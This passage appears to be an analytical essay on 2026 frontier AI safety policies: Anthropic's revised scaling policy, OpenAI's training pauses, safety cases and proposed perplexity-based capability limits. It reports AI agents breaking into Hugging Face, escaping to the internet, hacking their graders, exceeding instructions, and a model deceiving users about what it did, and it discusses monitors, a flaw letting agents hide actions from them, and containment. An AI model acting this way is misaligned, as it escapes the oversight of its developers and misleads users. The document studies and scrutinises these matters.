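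The standard of evidence also favours carrying on. If Anthropic can't tell how far along its rivals are, it lacks clear evidence of a lead, so it has no duty to delay. If one secretive laboratory reveals nothing about its safeguards, Anthropic lacks strong evidence that all its competitors are careful, so again it has no duty to delay. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information and will have to use its best judgement.

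An outsider would have even less information. The public might learn that Anthropic has a highly capable model, because the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already covered. But the public wouldn't know what models rivals are training, or when Anthropic stopped believing it had a lead. The policy doesn't expressly require Anthropic to announce that either circumstance has arisen.

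In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. Anthropic called this a clarification. The wording allows for a delay of any length or no delay at all.

### The changing meaning of "highly capable"

Everything in the appendix that could delay a model depends on the term "highly capable", and so does compulsory outside review. In version 3.0 the term meant that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July 2026. Under version 3.4, a model qualifies in either of two cases:

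1. Anthropic's models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
2. AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of automated research, and the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

Anthropic gives an example of what doubling means. If developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

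Anthropic compares the new speed with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much to research. Suppose that progress would have slowed to a threefold gain a year without AI tools, and that the tools keep it at its earlier ninefold rate. In Anthropic's sense the tools have doubled the speed, because two years of threefold gains make a ninefold gain. But progress is no faster than before, so the second case doesn't apply. Anthropic says it wouldn't consider the threshold crossed here, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and a steady trend may continue. That aim is reasonable, but it means that a developer could rely heavily on AI for its research without triggering either a delay or a compulsory review.

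### Goals that Anthropic grades itself

The threat of a pause was meant to push Anthropic's staff to build safeguards. Anthropic replaced it with the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment (making models behave as intended), protection against misuse, and policy. Anthropic says these goals are not "hard commitments", but it promises to grade its progress openly. One goal is to find weaknesses in its own systems more effectively than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Another is to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for signs of misconduct by people or models.

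Some of these goals are much easier to grade than others. Anthropic plans to "launch" ambitious research projects on security, which it can do without making anything more secure. The bug-bounty goal sets a real standard, but Anthropic holds the data needed to check whether it has met that standard.

Anthropic can change the Roadmap, but it says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it can't achieve it. It also says it will keep old Roadmaps online, so readers can see when a goal has been weakened, though only Anthropic knows whether that happened because priorities changed or because the work failed.

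### Risk Reports and their reviewers

Anthropic published its first Risk Report alongside version 3.0 and promised another every three to six months. Outsiders can check whether the reports appear on schedule. In each report, Anthropic must explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks, and must disclose missed Roadmap goals and noteworthy departures from the safeguards in the previous report.

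Extra rules apply if Anthropic determines that AI developers together impose a high absolute risk, and justifies carrying on partly because rivals would pose much of that risk anyway. Anthropic must then describe:

- what it knows about how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors';
- how the comparison affected its assessment;
- what good comes from its staying at the frontier;
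- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive can't approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. This is the closest Anthropic comes to promising the evidence needed to support the unilateral-slowing argument. But the duty applies only after Anthropic itself has concluded that the overall risk is high.

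Outside review under version 3.0 is strong, but it is compulsory only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. No model met that description in February 2026, though Anthropic was already running pilot reviews. Reviewers must be experts with no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to its staff. They receive an almost complete report and have 30 days to comment publicly. Their comments may include disagreements with the report's reasoning and complaints about Anthropic's conduct. A separate review, roughly once a year, covers whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not whether it made good decisions.

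Later versions of the policy strengthened outside checks in some ways and weakened them in others. From April 2026 the Trust could demand an outside review of any Risk Report and had to approve the reviewers, although a review done at the Trust's request may stay private. In July, Anthropic committed to disclosing every redaction in the public version of a report, which it said its previous report had already done. It also allowed different reviewers to read different sections, so there may be no reviewer who sees the whole argument.

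The July version also reduced the number of employees who see the complete report. Previously, all staff with ordinary clearance were to receive it, which Anthropic had presented as a safeguard because employees could object if the public version hid too much. Now at least 200 employees receive it, and the rest get a lightly redacted copy. Anthropic cited the company's growth and the sensitivity of some material. Two hundred readers are still a real check if they are free to speak up.

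### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, published a longer defence of it in his own name. He had helped devise the idea of such policies and wrote the Carnegie Endowment's paper on if-then commitments. He denies that a voluntary pause was ever a main goal. He says the policies were supposed to make companies work harder on safeguards, try out practices that governments might later require, and build agreement about the risks.

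Karnofsky says a policy pushes a company best when its goals are ambitious but achievable. He credits the old RSP with getting many departments to cooperate on making models resist users' attempts to extract help with weapons. But people generally understood ASL-4 to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers, and he saw no way to achieve that in the time available without something like a pause, potentially for years. Staff could try long shots or make small improvements and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

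Karnofsky's most important claim is that he felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that a model would cross the next thresholds within two years. If the company had declared that one had, its policy would have called for a pause or slowdown, which could have badly damaged the company and, in his view, brought the public little benefit. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements.

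The pressure Karnofsky describes is easy to believe. When the evidence is evenly balanced, a developer can avoid a certain and immediate downside by declaring that a threshold hasn't been crossed, with no visible harm from doing so. His admission is also credible because it doesn't flatter his employer. But outsiders couldn't detect the pressure, and they have only his word that it did no harm.

Another possible remedy is to keep the commitment to pause but let someone with no stake in the outcome decide when a model has crossed the threshold. Karnofsky favours outside review but considers it experimental. He worries that it will be hard to find reviewers who know the field and have no ties to Anthropic's staff, and to give them the standing to criticise the company over evidence it can't discuss in public. These are fair reasons to begin with pilots. But the current policy retains a milder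 form of the distortion he describes, because Anthropic still decides whether a model is highly capable, and concluding that it is could bring a delay or an unwelcome review.

Karnofsky also doubts that one company pausing alone would alert others to the danger. Since nobody can yet prove that the models are dangerous, he expects a company that paused now to look deluded and lose investors and recruits to its rivals. He thinks the leader in a race is better placed to propose a truce than a company that has dropped out. He grants that a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, and he has written a private document about what those might be, which Mowshowitz also mentions. He won't turn it into a commitment because he has little confidence that anyone can specify the circumstances well in advance. That explains why the document doesn't bind Anthropic, but it is a weaker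 reason for keeping the document private, because outsiders could learn a good deal about his view of rivals even from a nonbinding list.

### Honesty and trust

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0 but came to accept it after studying it more closely. They compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, and so fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and then used the exception for rivals, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they prefer.

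They still consider the loss of the promise serious. It meant that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would do more damage to Anthropic's reputation, and a real pause would have been a credible warning. They think a report in which Anthropic admits to unacceptable risk but defends the release anyway won't provoke the same reaction. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own promises and skip the new reporting. They suggest Anthropic could have limited the damage without giving up much, by committing to minimum staffing for its Roadmap goals or to board approval for releases above a certain level of capability.

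Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic was right to admit early that it wouldn't keep the promise, but he objects that people had relied on it. He argues that the old exception appeared to be only for emergencies, whereas Anthropic is now willing to reach dangerous thresholds first unless others agree to hold back. He concludes that the policy contains "no commitments, only statements of intent", and he expects developers to use the existence of worse rivals as an excuse for almost anything. He says he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost to itself.

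Some evidence that people relied on the promise comes from Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Habryka says Anthropic employees told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the RSP bound the company in advance. Some told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. He says Karnofsky was an exception and had always described the commitment to him as weaker.

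This is one person's recollection of private conversations with people he doesn't name, and Karnofsky says he has seen few specifics about who promised what. But the account matches what Anthropic wrote in public, and Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for the impression. Hubinger, whose 2023 exchange is on record, says he meant only that the policy made clear where the lines were, and that he never claimed Anthropic wouldn't move them. His words can be read that way. Still, he was answering someone who wanted to know when Anthropic would pause, and they couldn't learn that from lines the company could move.

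Habryka also thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He and Mowshowitz want the company to face consequences for having made the promise, so that developers have a reason to make only promises they can keep. Any future agreement to slow down together would depend on such promises. If Anthropic offered to slow down provided a rival did too, the rival would have to consider whether Anthropic might later decide that this promise was also a mistake.

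### The missing numbers

Anthropic's published reasoning covers every premise of the argument against slowing down alone except the last, that the harm from doing so outweighs the benefit of the extra care. The company gives no figure or range for any premise. Karnofsky adds that some companies close behind would treat a pause as an opportunity, but he declines to name them and doesn't say how close they are.

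The length of the pause matters most here. In the worked example, if a pause of several years leaves Anthropic with a 5% chance of keeping the lead, the total risk is 9.6%, well above the 6.8% from haste. If a six-week pause leaves it with a 75% chance, the total risk is only 4%. Karnofsky's objection to ASL-4 concerns long pauses. It is a good argument against a promise with no time limit, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had to give up promising short pauses as well. A promise to delay for up to three months when safeguards aren't ready would have limited the harm he fears and given outsiders something definite to watch for. Anthropic hasn't explained why it didn't make such a promise.

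### What a breach would look like now

Outsiders had some chance of catching Anthropic in a breach of the old policy. If Anthropic had released a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher and had not published an affirmative case for its safety, customers could have tested the model on such work, and anyone could have looked for the document. Critics could then have compared Anthropic's conduct with its promise, though Anthropic might have replied that the model fell just short of the threshold. Other breaches would have been harder to show because Anthropic had not defined ASL-4.

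Anthropic can still visibly break its policy, for instance by missing the deadline for a Risk Report or letting its ASL-3 protections lapse. But outside the two circumstances in the appendix, it can now release a model that it considers dangerous without breaking the policy, so outsiders can no longer show that such a release broke a promise. If its case for releasing the model rests largely on what competitors are doing, Anthropic has to say so in a Risk Report, compare itself with them, and get the consent of its board and the Trust. The old policy didn't require that comparison before Anthropic went ahead, so outsiders may now get a fuller argument to dispute.

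## OpenAI's pauses in 2026 and its proposed capability thresholds

In August and September 2026, OpenAI stopped parts of its training, held back its largest planned run and shelved a model it had expected to release in October. These pauses began six months after Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause. OpenAI had promised to halt development only for models at its highest danger level, so most of these decisions went further than its written rules required.

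### The Hugging Face breach and the August pauses

In July 2026 an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI models, later investigated the breach. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's first response. In its research clusters, OpenAI stopped all work in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It later let models run code again, under tighter restrictions, and assessed other jobs one by one before letting them resume.

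On 18 August, 11 days after concluding that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, it strengthened its research environments and attacked them to find weaknesses. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company said these measures were part of a general tightening and not solely a response to the breach, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

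The largest run was to wait until smaller runs and tests had produced "more evidence of alignment". OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it restarted the run on 28 August. It hadn't said beforehand how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had met its condition or relaxed it.

Other work had to wait until teams met a stricter security standard. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, as saying that teams would be unable to proceed for "as long as it takes to get there". This is better than a pause of fixed length, which ends whether or not the problem is solved. But OpenAI wrote the standard and decided which teams had met it.

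OpenAI's rules for stopping a single job are much more exact. Automated monitors watch its more capable models whenever the models use tools in training or testing. If a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. An inspector with access to the logs could check compliance with the 30-minute rule in an afternoon. OpenAI published no comparable rule for when to stop a whole training programme.

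### The September pause

OpenAI says an incident on 20 September led to its next pause. A research model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's account. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

Press accounts differ on the cause of the pause. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which is probably a dropped digit, because 11 days before 1 October is 20 September. The more important difference is how many incidents were involved. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026), ties the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks with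 little supervision) probed US government sites. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, also links it to a growing number of reports that agents had reached sensitive areas. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, attributes it to a series of incidents.

These accounts are compatible. The incident on 20 September may have been the immediate cause, while the earlier ones explain why OpenAI stopped so much of its work and not only the run in question. But the accounts suggest different tests of whether OpenAI restarted too soon. A company can plausibly fix a configuration error in 11 days. If the underlying problem was that OpenAI's agents kept going where they weren't allowed, closing a gap in the network would contain them without changing how they behave.

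The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. Like Anthropic's remark about stopping if it "came to believe differently", this condition depends on what the company itself believes. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, so for about three weeks the public had good reason to think the pause was still in effect.

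When OpenAI announced the restart, it said it had set teams of agents to break out of its own research systems. They succeeded in several ways, including by reaching the live internet, and the company then patched software and tightened its network. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a statement in which OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That does not rule out routes that take more effort to exploit.

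Outsiders can confirm a small part of this. OpenAI found one flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the Brotli project published a record of the flaw and released corrected versions. That record supports OpenAI's claim that it searched its systems for weaknesses, but it doesn't show when training stopped or restarted. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

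It is also unclear how much OpenAI stopped. When it announced the restart, OpenAI said it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, which leaves open whether pretraining ever stopped. If pretraining continued, OpenAI could have spent the 11 days building a more capable model while it repaired the systems it uses to train models after pretraining.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

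In late September OpenAI told the *Wall Street Journal* that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to a model less than a month old. Mowshowitz quotes the newspaper's report in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the new model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive and wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

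OpenAI said this model was a separate case from the ones whose training it had paused. OpenAI set no condition for releasing it later. It planned instead to put the same base model (the product of pretraining, before any further training) through more reinforcement learning and make other models from it.

Anyone can see whether a product called GPT-6.1 Astra has gone on sale, but only people with access to the model can check whether it was deceptive. A company could cite safety when it withdraws a model that is merely disappointing. Altman told CNBC that the decision to withhold the model was in the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* cited the same decision as an example of pacing. Both descriptions may be true, since customers don't want a model that deceives them about its work. But if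 the model was a bad product, outsiders can learn little from the decision about what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers wanted.

### Slowing down without an agreement

OpenAI paused without waiting for its rivals to do the same. The argument against slowing down unilaterally is weak for pauses this short. A developer with a six-month lead would lose about 6% of it by stopping completely for 11 days, which is a small loss if the work done during the pause prevents a serious accident.

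OpenAI may not have been ahead. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had a clear edge at the time with its model Opus 5.5, and he suggested that it was in a position to reciprocate. Under his proposal, Anthropic would release no new model at the level of Opus or its more powerful Mythos line until about the end of 2026, unless OpenAI released its next major upgrade or somebody else plausibly caught up. The public can observe both the date and OpenAI's release, and most developers' statements about slowing together include neither a date nor a rival's release as a condition. Whether somebody else has caught up is a matter of judgement, but outsiders can at least compare released models.

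His proposal would have limited releases but not training. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* mentions a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing advanced models that autumn despite their public calls to slow down. A company can pause some training and still release models it has already trained, so outsiders can't tell much about the pace of training from whether it releases a model.

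### Safety cases before training

Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI mostly judged models as they approached release. The Hugging Face breach showed the weakness of this approach, because the model that caused it had never been released.

In September OpenAI therefore proposed that developers should argue that a training run is safe before continuing it, ideally in the form of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to safety-critical industries. OpenAI applies the idea before deployment, while the system is still changing. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge with each more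 capable model.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the guidelines, which cover reinforcement learning and not the later use of a model inside or outside the company. They amount to an argument in three steps:

1. **Training doesn't teach the model to misbehave.** The developer removes tasks that a model can pass by cheating, and penalises attempts to exploit the test environment. It tracks whether the model recognises that it is being tested. Automated graders don't see the model's written reasoning, so that training won't teach it to evade the monitors that read that reasoning.
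2. **A model that misbehaves can't get out.** The developer repeatedly attacks its own containment, using versions of the model saved during training.
3. **If the model does get out, someone notices and stops it.** Live monitors alert a person on call and can pause the run automatically. The developer keeps records of the agents' actions in storage that nobody can alter afterwards.

The safety case is stronger than any of its parts if the parts fail independently. Three protections that each have a one-in-ten chance of failing would then all fail together one time in a thousand. But a model good enough at hacking to escape may also be good enough to disable the monitoring, and the weakness that METR and Redwood found, which could have hidden hundreds of actions, shows that this is a practical concern. A sound safety case would need an estimate of how often the protections fail together, which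 is much harder to get than test results for each one alone.

According to 杨, OpenAI wants several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, to review each safety case, and any of them should be able to veto the training run. The managers in charge of the training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. This would give people inside the company a reason to take the safety case seriously, though they all work for the developer whose run they are judging.

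In November OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases, and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees and then to release. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has also built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI has published guidelines for safety cases and an outline of the process, but no completed case for a named training run appears to be public. Without one, outsiders can discuss whether the guidelines are sensible but can't check OpenAI's argument about a particular training run for bad inferences or missing evidence.

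Altman told the United Nations Security Council in September that developers should not train AI systems unless they can make a strong case that people will stay in control of them. If a developer keeps that case private, the developer itself decides whether it is strong.

### Pachocki's proposal for a shared limit

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits that would apply to every frontier developer, whereas a safety case supports one developer's run. He wrote in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should commit not to cross a certain level of capability until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone". They would then agree on the next limit. He wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text.

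A model reads text in small units called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 in one place and 0.25 in another, the product of the two is 0.125. The square root of that, taken because there are two tokens, is about 0.354, and dividing 1 by that root gives a perplexity of 2.83. The model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely options. A better model that gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 has a perplexity of 1.58.

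OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number, which is 1.04 for the weaker model and 0.46 for the better one. Pachocki gives the following scores for OpenAI's base models. The middle column is a conversion, on the usual assumption that he uses natural logarithms:

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
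| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further transformative abilities, which he can't name in advance |

The differences look small because the average covers a great many tokens, including easy ones that every model gets right. Pachocki argues that progress in pretraining is the main source of surprising new abilities. Ordinary tests become less useful as models master them, but perplexity has remained useful since GPT-3.5 and would remain so even if AI took over much of the research. He thinks AI could conceivably produce many improvements in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

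In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, made a simpler proposal. They suggested that developers could agree to limit the growth of AI capability to a certain rate per year. They also expected that the most powerful projects would eventually need an international authority with powers to inspect them. Pachocki's limit links the pace of development more closely to safety, because it stays in force until developers can do something they can't do now, whereas a yearly limit expires when the year ends. But he names no inspector, and as International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes, citing Reuters, he doesn't specify the milestone or how anyone would measure it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds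 that he set no first limit and no date. His one example of a milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

### Where perplexity misleads

Pachocki himself notes that scores are hard to compare across companies because developers test on different text, train on different mixtures of data and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model reads "playground" as two tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5, while another reads it as one token with a probability of 0.25. Both give the whole word the same probability, yet the log-perplexity is 0.69 for the first model and 1.39 for the second. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggests measuring uncertainty per byte of text instead. Both models then score 0.2 bits per byte, because a probability of 0.25 corresponds to two bits and "playground" takes up ten bytes. This removes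 the effect of different tokenization, but developers would still need to agree on common test texts.

A more serious weakness is that perplexity doesn't register progress made after pretraining. Pachocki says that reasoning at length before answering drastically increases a model's abilities but leaves its score unchanged. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores in OpenAI's own figures, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 might have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki's plan does combine perplexity with "other measurements", and this example suggests that it would have to rely heavily on them.

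Nobody knows the lowest possible score, either. Some text is unpredictable however good the model is, so the score can't fall to zero. Suppose the floor for OpenAI's test is 0.60. The fall from 0.99 to 0.91 then removes about a fifth of the avoidable error, while an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error that remains. If the floor is much lower, the two falls remove more similar shares. If developers agreed to space their limits evenly, each step could therefore allow a larger jump in ability than the one before.

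Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. A perplexity score can't be used to tell whether a model can design a weapon or deceive its developer. It could still be a warning that new abilities are likely, but developers would then have to test for them directly.

### The value of figures that nobody can reproduce

OpenAI published its scores from GPT-3.5 onwards with the proposal, and Pachocki admits that this shows competitors more clearly where the company stands. The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that it kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The public can't reproduce the scores because it can't read that code or run the base models on it.

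Even the shape of the trend is in doubt. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, because OpenAI says the sample of text is small. Someone with the sample and the models could probably settle the question quickly.

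Microsoft has come closest to an outside check. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its model MAI-2 Base on the same text and reported a score of 0.819, about the same as the score for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are directly comparable because the two companies divide text into tokens in the same way. This shows that another company can use the test and get a plausible result. But Microsoft tested its own model, so OpenAI's figures still come only from OpenAI. Suleyman calls Microsoft's access to the text a special case.

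Publication was still worthwhile. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed it and hoped other companies would follow. The figures give outsiders a dated series, so if OpenAI later revises an old score or stops reporting new ones, people can ask why. They also help test OpenAI's belief that AI is about to transform pretraining, because later figures should show the change if it happens. OpenAI's curve steepens in 2026, but Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation.

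The series would be much less trustworthy as the basis for a binding limit. A low score now brings a developer prestige, but under a limit it could stop the developer's training. Each developer would have a reason to score a little worse on the official text, for instance by training on less material that resembled it. Outside assessors would need to run the tests themselves, using the developer's base models and text that the developer couldn't see beforehand. Fresh text from many sources would be better than one company's code, because a model can improve at code without improving equally at everything else.

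### "People must remain in control of the future"

On 30 November Altman and Brockman made the proposal company policy, or at least a statement of what they want the industry to do. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* contains two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how intelligent AI becomes "relative to people", and that these limits can rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is that a developer should demonstrate that it has sufficient safeguards before going past each capability threshold.

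They argue for the first principle because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. This is a stronger claim than the usual case for a pause, under which developers may continue once they have solved alignment. Perplexity doesn't help much with this principle because it compares models with one another on the same text and doesn't measure how far any of them is above or below people.

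The second principle is closer to something developers could apply. Altman and Brockman say the test for passing the first threshold should be monitorability, which OpenAI defines elsewhere as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. They chose it because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Brockman has explained that advanced models may do more of their thinking without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. If that trend continues, a model near the threshold would be less likely to pass than today's models, and a limit could hold for a long time, depending on the required score, which OpenAI hasn't proposed. InfoCom notes that the statement also leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what part governments might play. Altman called it "a high-level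 idea" whose details would matter a lot.

Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Their example is the September pause, which they say came "at a real competitive cost", though they don't estimate it. Because they mention no incident that caused the pause, it looks more like a free choice than it did in OpenAI's October account, which began with a model that had got onto the internet.

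If OpenAI doesn't know its rivals' standards, it has little basis for claiming that they are less careful than it is, and the unilateral-slowing argument depends on some belief of that kind. OpenAI would also struggle to provide the rigorous confirmation that its adjustment clause requires. Its rivals may still be less careful, but OpenAI should have little confidence in any estimate of the danger from falling behind.

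Shared standards could help OpenAI learn what it says it needs to know about its rivals, if developers had to show one another how they met them. Mowshowitz reported in September that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already planning a joint standards body for early 2027. The public might still learn nothing from such a body unless its members also agreed to publish what they found.

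## Anthropic's case for slowing and its six-week training delay

Anthropic said that no incident prompted the delay it announced on 30 November 2026, whereas OpenAI paused after its models had escaped. Anthropic's case for slowing therefore rests on what it expects to happen. Dario Amodei explained much of that thinking in two essays, on 12 September and 30 November.

### Why slow now and not in 2023

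In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense when people first called for one in 2023, because developers had no good use for the extra time. The models then couldn't act as coherent agents and were barely capable of deception or cyberattacks, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling dangerous models. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in the relevant ways, which makes time spent studying them much more useful.

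This is plausible for alignment research. But Amodei also says that slowing would give the public more time to deliberate about AI, and that was just as true in 2023. Nor can a developer use his argument to decide when to begin slowing, because next year's models will be more informative still, and a company could use the same reasoning to wait again. So he needs a reason to think that the danger is close, and he says two developments convinced him.

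Anthropic gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is getting better at building the next generation of AI. The second is the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei says that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every developer should act as if the July attack had happened to it.

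Outside evidence partly supports his claim about speed. Ortutay reports that METR, after studying Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. The estimate doesn't show that the acceleration began in the summer, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

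Anthropic had already called for an option to slow down in June, around the time of *When AI builds itself*, which its co-founder Jack Clark co-wrote. That month the company said its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its systems. It warned that full recursive self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). At that time, Anthropic pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same. In September Amodei still left slowing down to joint action, but he committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators whatever others did. By November Anthropic was slowing some of its work unilaterally.

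### A forecast with a date

Amodei's most specific prediction concerns a swarm of agents more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face but about as misaligned. He worries that within 6 to 12 months of the essay (between March and September 2027), such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

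The forecast could still have been right if September 2027 passes without incident, because it concerns what a misaligned swarm could do, and developers may by then have prevented one from getting loose, as Amodei urges them to. Evaluators could test this ability directly by putting agents into a sealed copy of a large network, switching off their safeguards, instructing them to attack, and seeing whether they can seize machines and hold them against defenders. If the best agents of September 2027 fail badly, Amodei was wrong about the timing.

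Evaluators can separately test behaviour by counting how often agents exceed their instructions. According to Freedom Bunker, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs in late July, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. These tests support Amodei's view that the problem isn't OpenAI's alone, though they don't show that Mythos would join a destructive swarm.

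### A year or two, against a lead of months

Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. Slowing down enough to gain that time would be hard, given his own estimates of the leads. In the second essay he says that the leading US companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds six to twelve months. If American developers reached the critical level a year or two later than they otherwise would, while Chinese developers kept their pace, the American lead would be gone.

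Amodei therefore needs China to slow as well, whether it agrees to or not. He proposes continued export controls and talks with China on safety. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks Amodei relies too little on the international part of this plan. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he says he believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowing, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown.

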